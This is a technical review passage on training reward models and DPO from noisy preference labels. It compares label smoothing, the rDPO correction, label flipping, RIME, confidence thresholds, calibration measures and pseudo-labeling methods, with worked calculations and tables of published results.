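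Another way to include ε is to predict the noisy label directly, as Christiano and colleagues do, with the loss −log[(1−ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ)]. Chowdhury and colleagues object that both this loss and the smoothed one are biased, because neither equals the clean loss on average. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats the objection. For the noisy-label loss, the bias affects the loss's value but not what the student learns. With enough data, the loss is lowest when (1−2ε)·σ(Δ) + ε matches the observed probability, which makes σ(Δ) equal the true p.

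The table compares how hard each loss pushes toward the labeled item when ε = 0.2.

| Student's probability for the labeled item | Hard label | Smoothed | Corrected (rDPO) | Noisy-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

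Only the noisy-label loss gives almost no weight to a label when the student confidently predicts the opposite. The corrected loss produces a larger update than an ordinary hard label on every pair, including the mislabeled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the average update is still in the right direction.

That argument requires right and wrong labels to affect the same parameters, so that their pushes can cancel. For a single pair, the corrected push never falls below ε/(1−2ε), or 0.33 in the table, so the loss has no minimum. A network that memorizes each pair separately would keep increasing the margin on wrong labels forever. The proofs in *Provably Robust DPO* rule this out by assuming bounded parameters and scores.

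Correction also requires more data. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, rDPO needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs to guarantee the same performance as DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

All four losses give the same ranking if data is unlimited and label errors are random. They differ in the size of the margins, which matters when reinforcement learning uses the scores, and in how easily a network memorizes the wrong labels.

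### Tests of smoothing and correction

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of which had flipped labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the true labels and scored the final reviews. The researchers trained one set of policies with DPO and another with PPO, using a separate reward model.

| Method | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Noisy, smoothed | Noisy, corrected |
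|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse but improved the policy trained with a reward model. This fits the evidence from soft targets that small margins do more harm in DPO than in a reward model. The experiment suits the corrected loss unusually well because the errors were random, the method used their exact rate, and the researchers had removed pairs whose true scores were close.

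rDPO's advantage was smaller with real preference data. The same paper used Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, whose error rate is unknown. Of the four values of ε tested for rDPO, 0.1 worked best, and smoothing used the same value. The win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved over the starting model by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with rDPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large.

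Smoothing also did poorly in a larger comparison by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*. They trained three language models on the UltraFeedback preference data without adding noise, and compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO on seven sets of prompts. cDPO lost to DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons, with an average win rate of 46%. A method called rDPO lost in 14 and averaged 49%. The experimental section credits rDPO to a different 2024 paper, so it's unclear whether this tested the corrected loss.

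Work on ordinary classification is more favorable to smoothing. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), Lukasik and colleagues argued in 2020 that smoothing reduces the effect of label noise, partly because it keeps the network's weights small. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reports that smoothing had shown promising advantages over corrected losses, with little theory to explain them. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal amount of smoothing and supports it with experiments on noisy labels. But *A Gift from Label Smoothing* also cites a finding from *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) that smoothing can hurt at high noise levels because it makes predictions too uncertain. One would expect this if smoothing shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk.

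### Using ten reward models to find wrong labels

Flipping labels requires some way to tell which ones are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same human comparisons, each time in a different random order. They used Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons, with 10% held out for validation. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's and averaged the difference over the ten models to get what they call the preference strength.

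A negative strength means the models contradict the human label. This happened on about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In a near-tie from the data, with a strength of 0.003, both responses answer a request for a running routine by asking what the person wants. In a strong pair, with a strength of 9.16, the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it.

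The researchers checked the measure by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

These percentages show when flipping makes sense. If a student starts out scoring both items equally, every label pushes it with a force of 0.5. If GPT-4 is right, 83.6% of the labels in the lowest group are wrong, so keeping them pushes the student away from the truth with an average force of 0.34. Discarding them has no effect, and flipping them pushes the student toward the truth by the same amount. Flipping labels with strength near zero would do slight harm, because slightly more than half of them are right.

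Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data.

| Pairs, ranked by strength | Result when trained on alone | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | less accurate than guessing | incorrect |
| 20–40% | about 50% accuracy | ambiguous |
| Highest 60% | much better, though the top tenth was not the best | normal |

Flipping the labels in each of the two lowest tenths improved the reward model trained on that tenth. This doesn't independently confirm the result in the table. It largely follows from it, because reversing every label in a training set teaches a model roughly the opposite scores. A model that would have been right on 45% of validation pairs should therefore be right on about 55%.

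Smoothing reduced the harm from wrong labels on the lowest tenth, as flipping did, but had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs. It also helped on the strongest tenth, where hard labels quickly drove the training loss to zero while the validation loss rose. The researchers think the model was learning superficial patterns there, and that smoothing pushed it toward more general features.

They also tested an adaptive margin, which requires a larger score difference on pairs with greater preference strength. The printed formula puts the preference strength μ outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so the intended loss is presumably −log σ(Δ − μ), where Δ is the student's margin. If Δ equals the ensemble's margin μ, the loss still pushes the student toward each pair's label with strength 0.5. The adaptive margin therefore makes strong pairs count for more but doesn't stop the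 student from learning wrong labels.

The full comparison compared ordinary training with four alternatives: the margin alone, flipping, flipping with the margin, and smoothing with the margin, which smoothed only the pairs with negative strength. Accuracy on the original validation labels was highest for ordinary training and the margin alone, but it peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. On validation pairs that GPT-4 had relabeled, and on those where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, the accuracy of these two methods fluctuated widely, while the three methods that dealt with wrong labels stayed stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fits noise shared by the training and validation labels. This is plausible, but it depends on trusting GPT-4 over the original raters.

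The clearest benefit came in policy training. The researchers ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. Late in training, the policy's distance from its starting point grew rapidly and erratically with the reward models from ordinary training and from the margin alone, but steadily with the other three. In GPT-4's comparisons of responses, the improvement was significant on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and smaller on 100 ordinary requests.

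### RIME: filtering and flipping in robotics

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines flipping with a filter. It builds on PEBBLE and compares each human label with the reward model's current prediction using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a hard label, the divergence is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the segment labeled as preferred, so it is low when the prediction matches the label.

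RIME reverses a label if the divergence exceeds 3·ln 10, or 6.91, which means the model gives the labeled segment a probability below 0.1%. This mirrors Park and colleagues' strictest threshold of 99.9%. RIME keeps a label if the divergence is below a lower cutoff and drops it if the divergence falls in between.

The lower cutoff changes during training. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the truly better segment a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a wrong label must have a divergence of at least

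−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.3, wrong labels have a divergence of at least 1.35. This bound separates right from wrong labels only if ρ is below ln 2, or 0.69, which means the model already ranks every correctly labeled pair correctly. In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. It then raises the cutoff by three standard deviations of the divergence at first, and by one later. This accepts more labels early in training, when the model is least reliable. RIME also gives the reward model a better start by first training it to predict a bonus for exploring new states.

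The experiments flipped up to 30% of a scripted teacher's labels at random. The table averages over five error rates, with ten runs each. The first three rows are total rewards and the last three are success rates.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50.1% | 42.6% | 85.7% |
| Sweep Into | 19.1% | 16.0% | 52.0% |
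| Hammer | 26.2% | 11.4% | 42.3% |

RIME did best on every task except Cheetah, where it tied with PEBBLE. SURF, the thresholded pseudo-labeling method, did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, although it had clearly outperformed PEBBLE when the labels had no errors. The reward model probably learned mistakes from the human labels and then repeated them with high confidence in its pseudo-labels. Developers who plan to use pseudo-labels may therefore need to clean the human labels first.

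At high noise, filtering contributed more of the gain than flipping. With 30% errors, removing the flipping step lowered the Walker score from 741 to 693 and the success rate on Button Press from 80.0% to 51.4%. Removing the filter but keeping the flipping lowered them to 492 and 35.1%. With 10% errors and no filter, flipping lowered success on Button Press from 92.7% to 89.8%, although Cheng and colleagues write that it always helped. These figures are averages of five runs, and the runs varied widely.

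They also report that label smoothing "almost fails" when 30% of the labels are wrong. It barely changed PEBBLE's scores on Walker and Quadruped, raised success on Button Press from 22.0% to 27.8% and lowered it on Hammer from 8.6% to 4.2%. But they tested only very light smoothing. Their smoothing parameter of 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05, which caps the margin at 2.94 and corresponds to ε = 0.05, a sixth of the actual error rate. A loss based on the absolute difference between prediction and label reached 71.2% success on Button Press. Like the noisy-label loss, it has a small gradient when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label.

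In a test of RIME, five students with no robotics background gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### Reversing labels while a language model trains

Some language-model methods also correct labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes one, PerpCorrect, which looks for wrong labels by comparing how well a language model predicts each of the two responses.

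After a period of ordinary DPO, Cho and colleagues' method measures how many standard deviations the policy's own margin in favor of each label is from the running average. A margin well above the average suggests that the label is correct, one well below it suggests that the label is flipped, and one near it suggests a tie. The method turns these three possibilities into weights on the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reversed label and a loss that draws the margin toward zero. If none of the possibilities stands out, the combined loss stays close to ordinary DPO.

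Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. One weakness is that it measures margins relative to the average. Once training has made most margins positive, a positive margin that is below average counts as evidence that the label was flipped, even though the policy agrees with the label.

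### Why a model can't flip its own labels

In self-training, flipping is useful mainly for the human labels that train the first model, or for labels from a separate teacher. A model's own pseudo-label favors whichever item the model scores higher, so the model always gives that label a probability of at least 0.5. The label's divergence from the model's prediction is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69, about a tenth of what RIME requires for a flip. A student may later contradict a label that an earlier model produced, but reversing that label is the same as labeling the pair again, which He and colleagues already do in every round.

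Flipping can also make correct labels wrong. Suppose people had labeled all five invented pairs correctly. The ensemble contradicts the labels on B with 86% confidence and on D with 98%. A rule that flips labels at 80% confidence would make both wrong, while RIME's 99.9% threshold would flip neither.

Smoothing does change a model that trains on its own labels, but it erases differences in confidence. With ε = 0.2, it pushes the model's confidence up with strength 0.25 on a pair at 0.55 and down with strength 0.19 on a pair at 0.99. Each pair, taken alone, settles at 0.8. In the invented example, all five pseudo-labels would get this target, so the wrong labels on B and D would count as much as the correct label on A. Treating them differently requires targets that vary from pair to pair.

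## Whether a large margin means a correct label

A confidence threshold τ limits the share of wrong labels to 1−τ only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as its confidence implies. The expected share of wrong labels is then the average of 1 minus the confidence over the kept pairs, which is often far below that limit. For example, if a threshold of 0.8 keeps equal numbers of pairs with confidences of 0.85 and 0.99, about 8% of the labels should be wrong, compared with a limit of 20%.

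The limit also holds for an underconfident model, and miscalibration below the threshold doesn't affect it. But if the model is overconfident above the threshold, the limit no longer holds. For example, the model could give every pair a confidence of 0.99 and be right on half of them.

| Rule | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Above τ, the model is right at least as often as its confidence implies |
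| Ensemble agreement | The same, for the pairs on which the models agree |
| Soft targets | Accuracy matches confidence at every level |
| Label smoothing | ε is close to the overall error rate |
| Flipping | When the model confidently contradicts a label, that label is wrong more than half the time |

A developer can also set a threshold without trusting the model's probabilities. If labels with larger margins are more often correct, the developer can raise the threshold until the error rate among held-out human comparisons above it is low enough. If the model mislabels five of 100 held-out pairs above the threshold, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The estimate applies only to pairs like the held-out ones.

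### What a calibration score leaves out

Researchers usually summarize calibration as the expected calibration error, or ECE. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for software-engineering agents, gives the standard formula, which groups predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

An ECE of 0.03 therefore means that confidence and accuracy differ by 3 points on average across all pairs. A strict rule keeps only a few of those pairs, and their accuracy can fall short of their average confidence by as much as ECE/κ, where κ is the coverage. For He and colleagues' Llama model, coverage was 8% in the first round and 47% in the third. With an ECE of 0.03, the shortfall could be as large as about 38 points in the first round and 6 points in the third.

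A low ECE also doesn't mean the predictions are useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the overall success rate, which would be 0.5 for preference pairs in random order.

### Calibration before and after self-training

The most direct evidence that confidence is reliable in self-training comes from calibration curves that He and colleagues plotted for their Gemma model. Before self-training, the model was underconfident, especially at predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds, the curve was closer to the diagonal over the whole range. The model's probabilities for the true labels, most of which had been near 0.5, also rose markedly. He and colleagues conclude that the extra confidence reflects better accuracy.

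Underconfidence is the safer error, because a threshold of 0.8 then keeps labels that are more than 80% accurate. But the same rise in confidence that brought this model closer to calibration could make an already calibrated model overconfident.

The curves are also weak evidence about unfamiliar pairs. He and colleagues don't say which pairs they used for the curves. Their confidence plot uses the rest of the same dataset, which resembles the labeled data and supplied the pairs for self-training. On other data, the model's confidence could be far from its accuracy. Before self-training, the model chose the right response on only 31% of the safety pairs in RewardBench. Since confidence is never below 50%, it was overconfident on those pairs by more than 18 points.

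### Newer measurements

Tests on separate benchmarks give mixed results. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles. It trained models on UltraFeedback, kept only settings with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.05 on validation pairs from the same source, and then tested on RewardBench. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1, though the smaller model was slightly overconfident when its confidence was high. The paper also attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to overconfidence, which its ranking of methods penalizes.

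*WildReward* (2026), which learns from users' conversations with chatbots, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3% on the RM-Bench benchmark. The researchers fitted two calibration parameters on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half, so the result shows what recalibration can do when labeled pairs from the same source are available. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench fell from 26.7% to 10.6% with the paper's training method and to 5.2% with an additional fine-tuning technique. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%. This ECE is for ratings of single responses as bad, normal or good, so it doesn't directly measure the reliability of margins.

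All these tests use fixed benchmarks, but many pseudo-labeling methods have to judge the outputs of a policy that keeps changing. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for FuturixAI, measured calibration on such outputs using the company's own judge, a language model that estimates the probability that a single math answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models, froze it, and used its probabilities as the reward for training a small Qwen3 policy.

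Over the 25,600 answers the policy produced during training, the judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge that used the same language model's next-word probabilities. The first judge's scores stayed 4 to 6 points below the answers' true accuracy throughout, with no sign of growing overconfidence. This is encouraging, but training lasted only 100 steps and used math problems, where answers are either right or wrong.

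The judge did become overconfident on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, compared with 36% in the calibration data. This drop in the share of correct answers could by itself explain much of the overconfidence. If nothing else changes, an answer with a 0.5 probability of being correct when 36% of answers are correct has only a 0.27 probability when 17% are. Preference pairs avoid this problem if their order is random, because each item is then equally likely to be the better one. But harder pairs, in which the two items are closer in quality, can still make a reward model overconfident.

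The same paper also directly tests a confidence cutoff. The table shows how many answers the judge scored above 0.9 before calibration and how many of those were correct.

| Task | Answers scored above 0.9 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 224 | 94% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 197 | 91% |
| MATH | 128 | 87% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49 | 76% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 487 | 74% |

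A calibrated judge would be right on more than 90% of these answers for every task. On code, which had the most answers above the cutoff, 26% were wrong, so high coverage doesn't mean that a cutoff is working well.

Recalibrating a judge on one task can also worsen its calibration on another. Parameters fitted on math lowered the ECE of the company's judge on all four other tasks, but raised the next-word judge's ECE on all four, including from 0.20 to 0.30 on IFEval. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found a similar problem in models that score individual steps of a solution. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success before calibration, and the standard calibration methods the paper tested did poorly on competition problems that differed from the data used to fit them.

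*CHARM* (2025) finds that reward models overvalue responses from particular language models, which can also cause confident errors. Suppose a reward model adds 4 points to every response from one language model. If both responses in a pair come from that model, the 4 points cancel. If only one does and it is truly worse by 1 point, it wins by 3 points and the pair gets the wrong label with 95% confidence. Pairs that combine responses from different language models therefore need more caution than pairs from a single one. *CHARM* corrects the scores with human rankings from Chatbot Arena. The correction was fitted on only two language models, but it also brought the scores closer to human preferences for two others.

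### Scores from different prompts

Training on preference pairs leaves an unknown constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt. The constant cancels in margins, but not when a rule labels single responses. A reward model can therefore be good at comparing responses and poor at judging them one at a time. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. When they used the sigmoid function to convert its raw scores for single answers into probabilities, the average was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, however, after calibration on 100 labels, the same model's probabilities were more accurate than those of the company's judge.

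*InfAlign* (2024) also shows how much scores vary between prompts. The researchers scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The relationship between a response's score and its rank among the 100 differed between prompts, so the same score could belong to one of the best answers to one prompt and a mediocre answer to another.

The unknown constant added to each reward model's scores can also distort an agreement test that compares raw scores. Two models may have the same margin on every pair while their scores differ by 10, which looks like strong disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each ensemble member's scores centered near zero. LEASE avoids the problem by comparing predicted probabilities.

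People could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require the prompts to match. When the prompts differ, the constants no longer cancel, so training has to fit the difference between the constants. The paper argues that the two responses in such pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable.

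### One cutoff for every prompt

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* labels responses individually, using one cutoff for all prompts. Its method, SSPO, trains a language model directly and scores each response by its average log-probability per token, times a constant. SSPO estimates the score distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the labeled pairs, then finds the cutoff that would misclassify the fewest responses. It labels each new response as winning if it scores above the cutoff and losing if it scores below, however close the score is to the cutoff. It then trains on each response as if it were paired with one that scores exactly at the cutoff.

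Log-probabilities can't shift by an arbitrary constant, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1. But their typical level still differs between prompts. For example, if a prompt calls for an answer with predictable wording, any sensible answer will have a high average log-probability.

The paper justifies the cutoff with a theorem that one exists with every preferred response in the labeled data above it and every rejected response below it, with probability at least 1−α. The theorem assumes that extreme scores are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, and that

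n·[exp(−t₁²/2σ₁²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ₂²)] ≤ α.

Here n is the number of labeled pairs, t₁ and t₂ are the distances from the cutoff to the average rejected and preferred scores, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure the spread of each group. The smallest experiments on general conversation used 611 pairs, so with equal spreads and α = 0.05, both distances must be at least 4.5σ and the group averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. If the averages are only two standard deviations apart and the scores follow a normal distribution, the best cutoff mislabels 16% of each group. Differences between prompts add to the spread, which makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. The paper presents the theorem as a conceptual foundation for a model that already separates the groups well, not as a guarantee for every model.

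SSPO still performed well. With 611 labeled pairs and about 21,000 single responses, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7%. The best of the other methods scored 18.2% with the same labeled pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. But with Llama 3 and 611 pairs, SSPO scored about the same as He and colleagues' method (14.8% and 14.9%).

These results don't measure how many pseudo-labels were correct. The single responses came from UltraChat, a set of detailed and well-organized answers, so the model could have improved by imitating them even if the cutoff was poor at separating good responses from bad ones. In one example, the trained model gives numbered steps for sewing on a button, much like an UltraChat answer that SSPO had labeled as winning.

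SSPO partly guards against early errors by giving the labeled pairs all the weight at first and reducing that weight as training continues. With 611 labeled pairs, it can fall to 2.9%, so pseudo-labels eventually dominate the loss. The schedule made little difference in the experiments with ten times as many labeled pairs, where Mistral scored 30.0% with it and 29.3% with a constant weight of 0.5.

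### Centering the scores and skipping unclear responses

PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, addresses both the unknown constants and the lack of an "unsure" option. For a labeled pair whose scores have average m and margin d, the Bradley–Terry loss trains only d, and PerSPL's centering penalty acts on m².

To show why this helps, Xu and colleagues consider comparisons between a preferred response from one pair and a rejected response from another. They prove that

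loss on comparisons across prompts ≤ Bradley–Terry loss + ¼·Var(m).

The less the pair averages vary, the more closely comparisons across prompts match those within a prompt. But centering doesn't measure how good the responses are in absolute terms. If both responses in a pair are excellent, the penalty still pulls the worse one's score below zero, so a positive score means something closer to "better than usual for this prompt" than "good."

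PerSPL next converts each user's scores into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases as the score rises. Preferred responses count as 1 and rejected ones as 0. Suppose a user's four labeled responses, from lowest score to highest, are rejected, preferred, rejected and preferred. The middle two are out of order, so the method averages them, giving fitted probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. PerSPL does not label a new response whose probability lies between 1−τ and τ.

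One weakness is that PerSPL fits these probabilities to the same comparisons used to train the reward model. If the trained model scores every preferred response above every rejected one, the fitted probabilities jump from 0 to 1. Nearly every new response then gets a label that looks certain, whatever the threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested centering and unlabeled responses separately and together. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons from users in the training set. The Reddit data come from real people, while the HelpSteer2 users are simulated. The simulated users' preferences differ more in the second HelpSteer2 setting.

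| Data | Labels only | Labels and centering | Labels and unlabeled responses | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, similar users | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, more varied users | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per user | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per user | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Centering alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, as expected if it affects only the constants that cancel within a pair. But whether the unlabeled responses helped or hurt depended on centering. With centering, the gains from unlabeled responses were smaller for new users, from 0.0 to 0.6 points, and only one of the four was clearly above zero.

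The evidence that centering makes pseudo-labels more accurate is less consistent. Centering raised accuracy among the most confident 10% of candidate labels by about 2.2 points on HelpSteer2, but the estimated change on Reddit was −1.2 ± 3.7 points. Centering may therefore help partly in other ways, such as by reducing the conflict between the loss on single responses and the loss on pairs.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues gradually replaced the unlabeled responses with ones from GPT-4 Turbo and Command R+, two language models that were not among the six that wrote the labeled responses. They flipped 20% of the labels at random in every condition, because accuracy with clean labels was too high to leave much room for improvement. With centering but no unlabeled responses, accuracy was 81.5%.

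| Unlabeled responses from unfamiliar models | Overall gain | Gain for users in training | Gain for new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 points | 4.25 | 2.17 |
| 25% | 3.07 | 4.13 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.14 | 3.24 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 2.27 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 1.54 | −0.21 |

The overall gain shrank by about four fifths but stayed above zero, while the gain for new users disappeared. The experiment measured only final accuracy, so it can't show whether more pseudo-labels were wrong or whether correct labels on unfamiliar responses were less useful. The users were simulated with reward models, and two unfamiliar language models are too few to show how well the method would work with much newer ones.

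### High scores from an optimized policy

Optimizing a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring responses more common, including both good responses and ones whose scores are too high. As the policy improves, its responses may also become more alike in real quality while moving further from the reward model's training data. Differences in score then depend more on the reward model's errors.

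A calculation shows how this can make a large margin unreliable. Suppose the predicted margin is the true difference in quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. A margin of 3 implies 95% confidence. The table uses invented standard deviations.

| Situation | Standard deviation of true differences | Standard deviation of errors | Pairs with a margin above 3 | Wrong labels at a margin of 3 |
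|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 2 | 1 | 18% | 0.4% |
| Responses closer in quality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7% | 9% |
| Also less familiar | 0.5 | 2 | 15% | 36% |

The share of pairs above the cutoff barely changes between the first and last rows, but the error rate rises from 0.4% to 36%, so a developer who tracks only that share would miss the increase.

Good calibration at the start doesn't prevent this. Training a policy on a calibrated reward doesn't generally give the same expected update as training on the true outcomes, although *SWE-RM* argues that it does. Suppose 70% of a policy's attempts succeed and the reward model scores every attempt 0.7. The model is calibrated, but its constant reward gives an expected update of zero, while training on the true outcomes would make successful attempts more likely.

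A calibrated model can also have a bias that the policy learns to exploit. If the longer response is better 70% of the time, a model that always favors it with 70% confidence is calibrated. A policy trained with that model learns to write longer responses. Once extra length stops improving the responses, the model's 70% confidence is too high.

This matters most for methods that label the current policy's behavior, such as those of Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Because He and colleagues labeled a fixed dataset, their calibration curves can't show how well confidence stays calibrated under optimization. Overrated responses produce some of the largest margins, so they pass a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold may not help much. In the last row of the table, 29% of labels would still be wrong at a margin of 4.6, where the model's confidence is 99%. It is safer to have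 people label some of the current policy's pairs above the threshold and measure the error rate directly.

An agreement test removes these pairs only if the reward models overrate different responses, and models in an ensemble often share such errors. Soft targets help little, because a target of 0.95 is almost as strong as a hard label. A developer could recalibrate the target with fresh human labels. In the last row, this would lower the target to 0.64 and the target margin from 3 to 0.58.

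Label smoothing doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so an inflated margin doesn't give a pair a more extreme target. But an ε that matched the error rate of the early policy's labels would be too small for a later policy's labels, which are wrong more often. Flipping labels is riskiest, because a model that overrates one response may reverse a person's correct preference for the other.

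## How strict a threshold should be in robotics and in language models

Raising a threshold gives the student cleaner labels, but it leaves fewer and less varied pairs, with less to learn from each. The two fields use very different thresholds. Park and colleagues use 0.99 and 0.999 for simulated robots, while for language models He and colleagues use 0.8 and Xu and colleagues use 0.6 to 0.9.

### How much a model can learn from its own confident labels

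A model's own hard label pushes the pair's margin up with a strength of 1 minus the model's confidence. Every pair that passes the threshold has a confidence above τ, so

push = 1 − σ(Δ) < 1 − τ.

A self-labeled pair can push the model with a strength of at most 0.2 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. A human label on a pair the model is undecided about pushes with a strength of 0.5, as much as 50 self-labeled pairs at the limit for a 0.99 threshold.

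This limit does not apply to a freshly initialized student, because its predicted probabilities start near 0.5 on every pair. Each label that passes the threshold therefore initially produces a gradient of about 0.5 in magnitude with respect to the student's logit, whether the teacher's confidence was 81% or 99.9%.

This changes which pairs are worth keeping. If the teacher is calibrated, the wrong labels at confidence p partly cancel the right ones, so the average push toward the better item is 2p − 1 times the push from a single label.

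| Teacher's confidence | Average push if the model continues training | Average push on a fresh student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

If the model continues training on its own labels, the push peaks at a confidence of 0.75 and is almost zero at 0.99. For a fresh student, it keeps rising with confidence. By this measure alone, the stricter threshold should go with the fresh student. In practice the reverse happens, since Park and colleagues continue training the same network with a strict threshold, while Xu and colleagues reinitialize theirs and use a looser one. But the measure omits the effect on other pairs, which is where any benefit has to come from, because a calibrated model gains nothing from becoming more certain about a pair it already rates at 0.75.

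The limit is also harder to apply to real methods. He and colleagues say they restart each round from the original checkpoint, but their pseudocode updates the previous round's model. Under the pseudocode, the push on each kept pair would start at no more than 0.2. Either way, the limit applies to their smallest model, PairRM, in the first round, because its original checkpoint also produced the labels. PairRM's RewardBench accuracy still rose by 10.7 points in that round, so small pushes can add up to a large change over 153,000 pairs.

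Park and colleagues loosen the limit by cropping the clips after labeling them. If the winning clip's advantage is spread evenly over 60 steps, a 45-step crop has three quarters of the original margin. A pair at 0.99 then drops to 0.97, and its push rises from 0.01 to 0.03. For a pair at 0.999, the push rises from 0.001 to about 0.006. These pushes are still small, and the loss weight λ multiplies them. Park and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 2 and found that tuning it helped more than tuning the threshold or the number of unlabeled pairs per batch.

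### Experiments that vary the threshold

Park and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 on the Walker-walk task, with 100 queries and five runs per setting. The three higher thresholds gave similar results, and 0.95 did worse. Park and colleagues reason that a choice between two classes may need a higher threshold than the 0.95 that earlier methods used for image classification.

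Suppose an image classifier with ten classes gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest evenly among the others. The top class then beats each rival by odds of 171 to 1. A two-way choice reaches those odds only at a confidence of 0.994. With 100 classes, the equivalent two-way confidence is 0.9995. Both confidences are close to the thresholds that Park and colleagues chose.

However, a calibrated classifier is wrong on 5% of the examples it labels with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of classes. The number of classes matters only if the probabilities are unreliable. It also can't explain why thresholds differ between robotics and language models, because comparing two chatbot responses is also a two-way choice.

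The sweep covers one task with error-free labels. Its lowest threshold is 0.95, so it doesn't show how a robot would do with the 0.8 that He and colleagues use.

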